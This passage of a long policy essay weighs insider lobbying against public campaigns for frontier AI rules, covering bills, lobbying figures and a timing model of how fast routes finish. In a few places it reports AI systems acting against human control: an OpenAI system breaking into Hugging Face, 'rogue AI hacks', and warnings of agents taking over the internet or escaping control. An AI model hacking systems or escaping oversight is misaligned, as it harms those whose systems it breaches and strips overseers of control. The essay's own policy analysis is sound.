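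Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that promises don't need to last as long if timelines are short. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a promise made in 2026 has to last only two years, and Google's lasted almost seven. But companies will have the strongest reasons to break a promise just before they build such a system, when a few months' lead could be worth more than ever. How long they kept promises about less valuable technology may therefore be a poor guide.

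### Who gets heard?

Industry has far more access to officials than its critics do. Segerie cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, on 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023. Companies and their trade groups had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society groups had 12 and academics had one.

These figures don't show who won the arguments. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, with rules for the most capable models despite opposition from some companies. Officials can also learn about dangers from industry, as Burnham may have done in conversations with Amodei and Hassabis. But they then depend on those companies for expertise, as politicians did in Culpepper's study of takeover rules.

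Advocates make this worse when they hide what they think. Segerie describes a submission that around ten organisations made jointly to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI. The organisations worried that officials would stop reading if they disagreed with a danger the text mentioned, so the final version named no specific risk. CeSIA, Segerie's think tank, refused to sign it, but had earlier removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more respectable. An official who has only met advocates who hide their views could reasonably conclude that nobody serious expects a catastrophe.

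Speaking frankly may hurt these groups less than they fear. ControlAI talks about extinction from the first meeting and still wins many supporters. The heads of the largest AI companies have also publicly warned about rogue AI since September 2026, so an advocate who does the same now sounds less eccentric. Employees have more to lose, since managers may stop inviting them to meetings if they object too often.

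Officials can also be as slow as voters. Segerie points out that no government requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, even though experts have recommended it for years and the US government's AI plan endorsed it. Segerie's example of fast diplomacy is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which countries set up in four years. A similar effort begun in July 2026 would finish in July 2030, well after many of the forecast dates for superhuman AI researchers.

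### Do insiders need an angry public?

Some of Segerie's readers objected that elected officials want to keep their jobs, so persuading the public is one way to persuade officials. Segerie replied that the link between public opinion and officials' decisions is too loose and slow to matter much on short timelines. But the link was quick in September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill within a week of Coxon's resignation.

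Resignations give a rough test of whether insiders depend on public attention. One reader commenting on Shlegeris's post counted about six people who had left OpenAI by early 2025 while openly criticising its attitude to risk. None of them had nearly as much effect as Coxon, who resigned from a different company after months of news about AI hacks. A threat to resign probably worries executives more when they expect the public to listen. But AI was also far more capable in 2026, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from public attention.

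The accord fits the same explanation. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that companies had to build public confidence in the technology, and that need gives executives a reason to make concessions. The companies may also have wanted to avoid stricter laws, which are a more credible threat when voters care about AI.

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, when only 11% of Americans put AI among their top five issues. The company's system had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and managers could see that this was bad for business without pressure from voters. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 were not responding to public anger either. Insiders seem able to get short delays and technical safeguards when these also serve the company's interests. Public pressure matters more when a measure would make the company lose its lead.

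Employees may also use their leverage against caution. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many employees held shares whose value depended on the company's success. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to fire him, but it had too little support among staff or the public to keep him out.

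### What changes without competitive elections?

Chinese voters cannot remove their government over AI, but its leaders can regulate quickly when they want to. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August. The government could drop these rules just as quickly, though, and much of what they covered was political content.

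Chinese officials still respond to some kinds of public pressure. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 county governments. Officials were considerably more likely to answer when the message threatened collective action or a complaint to higher authorities. The government also abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities, though the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy may also explain that decision. People had experienced those controls every day, and they would find it harder to organise around a future danger from AI, especially if censors removed warnings about it.

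Insiders in China have fewer options as well. An engineer who resigned and posted a warning like Coxon's couldn't count on it staying online, and would have no opposition party or independent court to turn to. Foreign campaigners can't brief Chinese leaders one by one as ControlAI briefs British MPs. The nearest equivalent is contact between scientists, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western researchers have agreed on joint statements about AI risks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these statements affect the leadership.

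A plan that needs both the United States and China cannot rely on American public opinion alone. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project with Greenblatt among its authors, depends on an agreement between the two countries by 2029. Even if an overwhelming majority of Americans supported such an agreement, Chinese voters would have no way to demand one. Advocates would have to reach China's leaders through officials and scientists. In the United States, a formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, whose members must face voters.

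## Should advocates make AI a bigger public issue?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to try to make AI a bigger public issue. Supporters think politicians won't impose costly rules on AI companies until voters demand them. Critics expect bad rules to result, because voters' demands will depend more on prices, jobs and party loyalty than on what makes AI safe. So far, the growing public attention to AI has done less harm than critics feared, but it hasn't produced a federal law on frontier AI.

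### The case for keeping quiet

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, set out the critics' case in *Seductive Salience* in April 2026. He argues that AI affects people through complicated systems, so voters can't easily see what it is doing. Once AI job losses become a prominent issue, for example, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it. He also expects politicians to attach AI to the causes they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders, who opposes corporate power, now wants a pause, and Josh Hawley, who opposes big technology companies, now attacks AI developers.

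If factory closures raise unemployment, voters might demand stricter AI rules even in a year when AI companies have made their models much safer. If the economy then booms while the models become more dangerous, that demand might fade when it is most needed.

Brulle and colleagues found that the economy and politicians' statements drove public worry about climate change, which gives Leicht's argument some support. The events of 2026 fit it less well. In an August interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he doubted that catastrophic risk would become a big political issue, because most incidents scary enough to move voters would be catastrophes. AI's salience later rose alongside hacks and warnings that were at least about AI, and none of them was a catastrophe.

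Leicht wants to keep frontier safety rules and international treaties out of public debate, but not every AI issue. In these two areas, he thinks a slightly wrong rule can be worse than none. Strict conditions on releasing a model, for instance, could lead a company to keep its most powerful systems for internal use, where outsiders know less about them. He wants advocates and companies to settle such matters in private, and to use their political spending to persuade politicians to talk about something else.

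He makes exceptions for issues that will become prominent anyway, such as jobs, and for measures that could never pass without public pressure, such as large payments to people who lose their work. In these cases, he advises advocates to give politicians workable ideas early. For example, they might explain to a populist why a higher corporate income tax is better policy than a tax on AI use and works just as well as a slogan.

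Leicht also thinks public anger is effective for blocking proposals. His example is the campaign against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which united Nashville musicians with people who fear human extinction from AI. These groups only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium, and they had no shared position on what Congress should do instead.

His advice to delay was easier to follow in April than it is now that AI has become more prominent.

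### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Leicht's main example of the dangers of salience is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on March 25. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the House version in June. The bill begins with quotations from executives who expect AI to replace huge numbers of workers, and from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

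The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that did all of the following:

- require the federal government to approve AI products before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates with the public
- ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of local communities

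Those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The moratorium would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as other sites that use more than 20 megawatts and have the dense or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the export ban would presumably apply to most American allies.

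As a safety measure, the bill has a large gap. It would slow the growth of computing power but wouldn't limit what companies do with the data centres they already have, so a company could go on training a dangerous model there. Construction also couldn't resume until Congress agreed on jobs, wealth, energy and safety, which might take many years.

Leicht calls the bill an ineffective version of a bad idea and says it has basically no chance of success. He thinks the Democratic left would have turned against AI anyway, because AI fits its case against corporations, but that safety advocates sped up this shift and added their own concerns. He thinks the advocates should have worked out beforehand what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose.

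Sanders has since changed his target. In September, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

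Starting with data centres didn't stop Sanders from addressing dangerous models directly in the September bill. But the bill also shows why Leicht worries about precision. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, so someone would have to decide how many other abilities a system must surpass humans in to meet the definition.

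### The case for going public

Holly Elmore made the general case for public advocacy in 2023, before most people in AI safety took it seriously. They had mostly tried to influence companies and officials from within, and Elmore argued that this works better when others apply pressure from outside. In Elmore's example from animal welfare, the Humane League campaigned against the meat producer Tyson while the Good Food Institute praised Tyson for investing in meat grown without animals. A company under attack has more reason to cooperate with its friendlier critics. AI companies facing an angry public might likewise welcome independent testers they would otherwise turn away.

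Elmore also warned that silence wouldn't keep AI out of politics, because companies and politicians would tell the public their own version. Elmore prefers to demand a global pause on frontier AI until it is safe to continue. Most people can understand that demand without technical knowledge, and it requires companies to prove that their systems are safe. Advocates would explain what a law should achieve, and legislators would work out the details. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 online essay, asks people who want strict global regulation but avoid electoral politics how it will happen without a political movement behind it.

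The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the technical problem of AI safety for two decades, made a similar change. It announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were its new top priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about researchers solving the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development.

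In its communications strategy, MIRI names policymakers as its main audience, but says it must reach the public too because elected officials want to please voters. It also rejects the usual advice to be diplomatic, because it expects ordinary political bargaining to reduce any strong proposal to a useless compromise unless the people bargaining believe that superintelligence would kill them and their children. Leicht shares MIRI's worry about badly designed rules, but blames public attention for them rather than quiet compromise.

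The largest product of MIRI's new strategy is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book at a hearing and recommended it. MIRI described these results in a fundraising appeal, though it admitted it didn't know how much action would follow.

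The book doesn't seem to have made AI a voting issue by itself, since AI's salience was still low three months after publication. Audiences who seek out the argument often accept it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a Harvard event about the book in March 2026, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%. But the views of 89 people who chose to attend are a poor guide to what voters think. The book's clearest effects have been on politicians.

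Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, went further than Elmore or MIRI in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), which advised advocates to stop trying to persuade elites. Ruthenis reasoned that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and haven't heard the argument before. By February 2025, AI researchers, US policymakers and people who argued about AI online had heard it. Ruthenis thought those still unconvinced would change their minds only after a disaster that killed millions. But most of the public still thought of AI as a chatbot, and many didn't know that its developers can't fully explain how it works.

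Ruthenis was probably right that the public would take the danger seriously once it paid attention, but too pessimistic about officials. Mythos later changed minds in Trump's administration, and ControlAI won over many British lawmakers, both without a disaster on that scale.

Ruthenis also thought that protests had come too early. People who first hear about the danger through a small, strange-looking protest may dismiss the next warning too. Elmore, whose San Francisco protests were drawing 25 to 40 people, replied that big protests grow out of small ones. Another reader disagreed, citing experience of large internet-freedom protests that had no such build-up. Elmore acknowledged that neither side had good data. Germany's response to Fukushima suggests that an existing movement can be valuable even if it doesn't grow until a major event.

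### What could go wrong

Elmore considers polarisation the biggest risk of public advocacy, and imagines President Trump adopting the phrase "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting it overnight. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a data-centre moratorium but warns that partisan framing could break up the coalition behind it. A reader of Transformer argues that a purely left-wing movement will not influence a right-wing administration.

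Having a left-wing sponsor hasn't stopped some Republicans from supporting a pause on data centres. Sanders was the first member of Congress to support a moratorium, in late 2025, and most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, the Republican nominees for Michigan's Senate seat and Pennsylvania's governorship both supported some kind of pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). New York had also passed a one-year moratorium on the largest centres.

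None of the nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates Axios asked endorsed Sanders's call to halt AI development itself, though almost none criticised it. The parties also haven't yet fought over a major federal AI bill, and they took years to divide over climate, so one year without much partisan conflict over AI is weak evidence that they won't divide over it later.

Public anger may also go to the wrong target. Yglesias (2026) argues that people who oppose data centres are worried about local effects, not AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, fear that the dispute distracts from the growing power of AI companies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* casts doubt on whether data centre opponents and AI safety advocates can work together. Some opponents think warnings of extinction are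 industry hype, while some safety advocates think the complaints about water use are greatly exaggerated.

Local campaigns against data centres do affect the industry. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites an estimate that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But activists who have stopped a nearby data centre may feel that they have achieved their goal, so advocates who want rules on dangerous models will probably have to ask for those rules specifically.

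Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, warns advocates in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* against campaigning on water use or job losses when they fear extinction. He argues that people notice when someone gives reasons they don't hold, and that fixing these smaller problems would leave the risk of extinction in place. He recalls a dinner where worried guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of a self-improving AI killing everyone.

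Leicht's fear of blunt rules is harder to dismiss. Elmore admits that a pause could backfire if it limited computing power while researchers kept finding better ways to use it. When the pause ended, the next model might be far more capable than anyone expected. Elmore still supports a pause because it would give safety researchers time, and sees the slowness of regulation as an advantage. US agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete a federal environmental assessment, and a similar delay to frontier AI could be valuable. But a delay would help only if it applied to the dangerous work.

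So far, bills such as the SAFE AI Act draft have become both tougher and more detailed while public attention has grown. However, the frontier AI laws that have passed, in California and New York, came from quiet politics, and both are mild. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law under public pressure, so nobody knows how precise one would be.

Advocates could also lose credibility if short timelines prove wrong. This worry dates from 2023, when leading scientists and executives were warning about extinction. If dangerous AI turned out to be decades away, people might remember those warnings as a false alarm and ignore later ones when the danger was real. Others replied that AI would keep doing startling things in the meantime, so nobody would dismiss the subject as silly. But people may relax if they use AI every day and nothing terrible happens.

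Some forecasters pushed their dates back in early 2026, and public concern grew anyway. This is only weak evidence that revised forecasts don't reduce concern, because few voters had heard of them. A better test will come in mid-March 2027, six months after Amodei warned that rogue agents could "possibly" take over the internet in that time. If they haven't, opponents will quote him without the "possibly". Advocates can reduce this risk by describing what AI systems can do and saying openly that nobody knows the timeline.

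Violence could damage advocates' credibility faster. Safety groups condemned an attack on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, but some people hostile to AI celebrated it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that such an attack was foreseeable, because the movement had frightened people before building a broad coalition that could turn their fear into political action. If so, advocates who raise the alarm also need to give people something lawful and useful to do.

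### Who should decide?

Even if private negotiation produced better rules, it might be wrong for a few people to set them before the public has had a say. Bernie Sanders's Senate office objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill quotes a call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in". Elmore feels it is wrong not to warn people about a danger to their lives.

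Leicht says this objection keeps him awake. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to look for a solution during their terms, after which voters can judge them on the result. He would give them a quiet period until at least the run-up to the 2028 presidential election.

Much of this is ordinary representative government. Legislators settle most technical questions without a mass campaign, and voters don't usually feel cheated. But voters can only judge decisions they know about. Leicht also wants companies and advocates to spend money keeping politicians away from the subject, which would give private groups influence over what voters hear and is different from giving representatives time to work.

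Voters can judge officials after the fact only if they can still reverse what those officials did. A new Congress could replace a weak auditing rule in 2029, but it couldn't reverse the creation of a superintelligence that had already escaped human control. The same problem arises if officials do nothing, since a company that builds such a system has made the decision for everyone.

Public campaigns can have legitimacy problems too. A few donors and organisers choose the message, and someone who joins because of a false claim about water use hasn't agreed to a global halt on AI. The legitimacy argument is therefore strongest as a case for being open and honest, and doesn't show that advocates must build a mass movement.

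### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about how large the danger is. MIRI expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. A review in Lawfare, a law and security publication, argues that this prediction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system is built. Leicht takes AI's risks seriously but concedes that people who think doom is very likely will accept even unreliable progress.

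To see why, suppose a clumsy law has a 30% chance of halving the risk of catastrophe, a 30% chance of raising it by a quarter and a 40% chance of making no difference. With these invented numbers, the law cuts the risk by 7.5% on average. For someone who thinks the initial risk is 40%, that is a cut of three percentage points, which could justify a great deal of economic harm. Someone who thinks it is 2% would expect a cut of only 0.15 points and may reasonably prefer to wait for a better law.

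But if the law were as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, it would bring no expected benefit at either level. So the two sides also need to settle whether rough rules help on average. Elmore thinks they do, because almost any delay gives researchers time. Leicht thinks rules on frontier AI can easily make things worse. The answer probably varies by rule. A requirement to let outside inspectors into AI companies could be useful even if badly drafted, but a limit on computing power that didn't cover internal projects might push the most dangerous work into those projects, where outsiders couldn't see it.

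Leicht and Elmore also disagree about whether AI companies will compromise without public pressure. Leicht expects sensible companies to accept moderate rules now to avoid harsher ones later. The record so far supports Elmore more. Leading the Future fought Alex Bores over a fairly mild state law, and companies signed the White House Accord only after weeks of public alarm.

Leicht's strategy also depends on public pressure, even though its methods are quiet. He wants companies to compromise because they fear a populist backlash, so someone has to make that backlash believable. If advocates and companies kept AI out of politics, the companies would have less reason to compromise.

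## Which routes could finish in time?

AI companies can change their own policies within weeks, and state AI laws have taken one to two years from introduction to effect. Either route could therefore finish before transformative AI arrives, even if timelines are short. A campaign to change national attitudes would probably finish too late on short timelines, but it might still be worth more than a quicker route if it led to much stronger rules.

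### How long do AI laws take?

| Measure | Proposed | Approved | In effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

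State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). He added its main transparency requirements only on July 9, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and Governor Newsom signed the bill 82 days later. But Wiener was using recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, and Newsom had already vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* starts its account with that bill, in February 2024. Counting from then, California took almost two years to get a law into effect.

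The law that passed, SB 53, was also much weaker. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and to undergo annual outside audits, but SB 53 requires neither (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it didn't apply to the incident. A year after SB 53 passed, California was still deciding how to implement it, according to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*.

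New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act 11 weeks after its introduction in the state senate, based on the dates in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, about 18 months after the legislature passed the original bill (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

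New York also had to find people to enforce the law. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, about six weeks before the deadline for companies to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

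States that legislate later can save time by copying earlier laws. By October 2026 Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law with similar elements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU took 37 months to approve its AI Act, by the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules while the bill was under consideration, much as Wiener did with SB 53. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, negotiators reached a deal about a year later, and the EU could enforce the new rules from August 2026. So even with a bill under way, enforceable rules took 44 months from the surge of attention.

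The EU then postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, and the law granting it came into force six days before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists August 2028 as the start date for the last major rules. The EU did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for transformative AI.

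Treaties can be faster than any of these laws. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and took ten days to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the treaty in September, and it came into force on October 10, less than three months after the talks opened. However, the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they finished quickly by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections. Countries can't detect an AI training run from far away, as they could an atmospheric explosion, so an agreement to limit AI research would probably face the inspection problem that the 1963 negotiators avoided.

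### The American calendar

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of the frontier AI bills will have to introduce them again. The new Congress will sit until January 2029, and the next federal election is on November 7, 2028. Voters who want to replace a member of Congress over AI will have to wait almost two years, apart from the occasional special election, and a new president won't take office until January 20, 2029.

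The threat of losing an election can affect politicians before the vote. Candidates for 2028 will start taking positions in 2027, and many members of Congress will face primaries in spring 2028. A campaign to frighten current members has more time than one to replace them.

The timing is better in California, because the governor-elect has promised to work on AI safety legislation from January. But Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in early 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To take effect sooner, it would need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or would have to be passed as part of the state budget. The governor could also use an executive order or emergency powers. California can do the preparatory work quickly, as it did with its November report on AI safety, which came out two months after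 Newsom ordered it.

### A simple timing model

Suppose that, for as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived, it is equally likely to arrive in each month. Let m be the median, meaning that AI has a 50% chance of arriving within m years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is then a half after m years, a quarter after 2m years and an eighth after 3m years. So the chance that a route taking t years finishes first is:

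2^(−t/m)

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how the answer depends on m and t, and aren't forecasts.

| Years needed (t) | Something that took about this long | Chance of finishing first if m = 3 | Chance if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SB 53, from introduction to effect | 79% | 93% |
| 2 | RAISE Act, from introduction to effect | 63% | 87% |
| 5 | EU rules for general-purpose models, from first proposal to enforcement | 31% | 71% |
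| 20 | Belief that smoking causes lung cancer, from 39% to 81% | 1% | 25% |

With m = 3, a campaign that needs 20 years has almost no chance of finishing in time, while one that needs two years probably will. The same model can be applied to waiting for the next presidential election. If a new president takes office in January 2029 and gets an AI law into effect within a year, as fast as SB 53, the law would arrive a little over three years after December 2026 and have about a 49% chance of being in time.

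Paul Christiano's forecast leaves much less time. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and that chance stays the same every year, m is about 1.7. A one-year route then has a 67% chance of finishing first, and a five-year route has a 13% chance.

The assumption of a steady chance also favours slow routes, because with m = 3 it leaves a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI takes more than ten years. Someone certain that it would arrive in exactly three years would give a two-year route a 100% chance of finishing first and a five-year route no chance. Most forecasters hold a view between these two.

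### How much better must a slow route be?

A slower route can still be the better choice if it achieves more. With m = 3, a one-year insider route has a 79% chance of finishing in time and a five-year public route has a 31% chance. If both are otherwise equally likely to succeed, the public route has to do about 2.5 times as much good to be worth as much as the insider route. With m = 10 it has to do only 1.3 times as much, and with Christiano's figure about five times as much.

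A recent decision by Anthropic helps show whether 2.5 times is a lot. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The legal wait would be four to six times as long and would also apply to Anthropic's competitors. If a wait's value is proportional to its length, the law would be clearly better than the company's policy even if it took five years.

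But Anthropic has already adopted its policy, while Congress may never pass the law. If the law has a one-in-three chance of passing, it has to do about 7.5 times as much good, rather than 2.5 times. The extra length alone would no longer be enough, so the case for the law would depend on how much it matters to bind the other companies. It probably matters a lot, because a company that waits alone may fall behind. In November, some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors didn't. According to a *New York Times* article quoted by Hashim and colleagues, Amodei rejected the idea.

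The five-year estimate for the public route is only an assumption, and some campaigners are trying to move much faster. In *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (2026), a campaigner who posts as Ben AI Safety hopes to turn California's November report into law by getting people to phone state legislators. The plan is to go from 50 calls by December 1, 2026 to 23,552 by May 1, 2027.

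The target is far less precise than it looks, because it comes from a rough model of how messages affect legislators. The schedule also requires the total to roughly quadruple in each of the first two months. Still, the plan avoids the slowest part of the public route, because it only requires existing supporters to make phone calls.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the speed of AI progress and the speed of the campaign are unrelated, but more capable AI attracts more attention. Suppose transformative AI will arrive in either three years or ten, with equal odds. A public campaign would take two years in the fast case, because alarming incidents would keep AI in the news, and eight years in the slow case. The campaign would finish in time in both cases, but someone who relied on its average length of five years would expect it to finish in time only in the slow case.

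AI's salience rose ten points between August and October 2026, amid news of AI hacks, which is some evidence for this link. Greater attention can make a legislature vote sooner, but writing technical standards and training inspectors would still take time. The most alarming incidents might also come too late for even a two-year campaign to finish in time.

A campaign may also deliver some of its benefits before it ends. Suppose a five-year campaign delivers a fifth of its benefits at the end of each year. With m = 3, the expected share delivered before AI arrives is 53%, compared with 31% if all the benefits came at the end. The public route would then have to do only 1.5 times as much good as the one-year insider route. Some goals can't be achieved in parts, though. If an international pause needs both the United States and China, getting only one of them to agree may achieve very little.

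The routes can also reinforce each other. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so these insiders turned to the elite route for something they couldn't get from their employers.

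Public support can help other routes long before it produces a law of its own. Suppose a lobbying effort in California has a 20% chance of success this year, and angry phone calls from a public campaign raise it to 30%. Treating the campaign as a separate five-year project would leave out this earlier benefit.

Finally, the model counts anything that finishes late as worthless. That is right if an AI system has escaped human control, since voters could do little about it. But if people remain in control, governments will still have to decide who may use the new systems and who gets the wealth they create. Suppose a late success is worth a quarter as much as one that comes in time. With m = 3, the five-year route then has to do about 1.7 times as much good as the one-year route, compared with 2.5 times before.

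All four changes tend to help the slower public route, but not enough to make a 20-year campaign viable. Even if success after transformative AI arrives is worth a quarter as much as success before it, a 20-year campaign with m = 3 gets nearly all its expected value from the later period.

### Dividing effort when nobody knows the date

One argument for the 6-to-12-month plans that Jurkovic (2026) recommends in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* is that few people are working on them. Moses cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. If that is right, a sixteenth person could make a real difference. The hundredth would add much less, so the argument supports moving some people into this work, but not everyone.

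Changing forecasts are another reason for caution. An organisation that rebuilt its plans whenever Jurkovic's median date for AGI moved would have done so twice in 2026. Hiring staff and earning an official's trust can take longer than the time between those changes.

Planning around a range of dates is safer. If someone thinks m = 3 and m = 10 are equally likely, a five-year route has a 51% chance of finishing first, the average of 31% and 71%. A 20-year route has a 13% chance, nearly all of it from the case where m = 10, so anyone working on a 20-year project should design it for a world in which AI develops slowly.

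A single person can't easily plan for every possible deadline. Some people in AI governance therefore suggest that individuals and small groups each pick one, while large funders make sure that someone covers the others. A funder might put half its money into state laws and company policies that could take effect by 2028, and the rest into the 2028 elections and slower work on public understanding. The right split depends on how good the available projects are, which the timing model doesn't measure.

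Short deadlines also make it more reasonable to take risks. If an organisation is needed by 2027, a funder may have to back good founders instead of waiting two years for better ones. But some quick plans could do lasting damage if AI develops slowly. An advocate who ruins a relationship with a senator to win a vote in 2027 may need that senator's support in 2032.

Other work is useful on almost any timeline. Jurkovic recommends that outside groups measure AI progress, how far AI is automating AI research, and how companies divide their computing power. Governments would need that information for a pause in 2027 or for ordinary regulation in 2035. Drafting a good bill and training auditors would also be useful on either timeline. If an incident suddenly makes Congress willing to act, having this work done will save time.

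Supporters of a pause on frontier AI need a forecast because they have to win before the AI they fear gets built. The forecast helps them decide whether to spend next year working in Sacramento or preparing for the November 2028 elections. Some supporters say that advocates should instead choose a demand that doesn't depend on forecasts and stop worrying about them. They think a pause makes sense at any level of capability, so a new model doesn't force them to change the plan. This gives a pause an advantage over a proposal that targets one particular system.

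They are more persuasive about a mistake that people with short timelines often make. Some give up a promising project for a quicker but worse one because the promising project's best results would come in 2029, after their median date for AI's arrival. By definition, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives after the median. And a project that peaks in 2029 may already be doing some good in 2027, so the quicker one might not achieve more by then.
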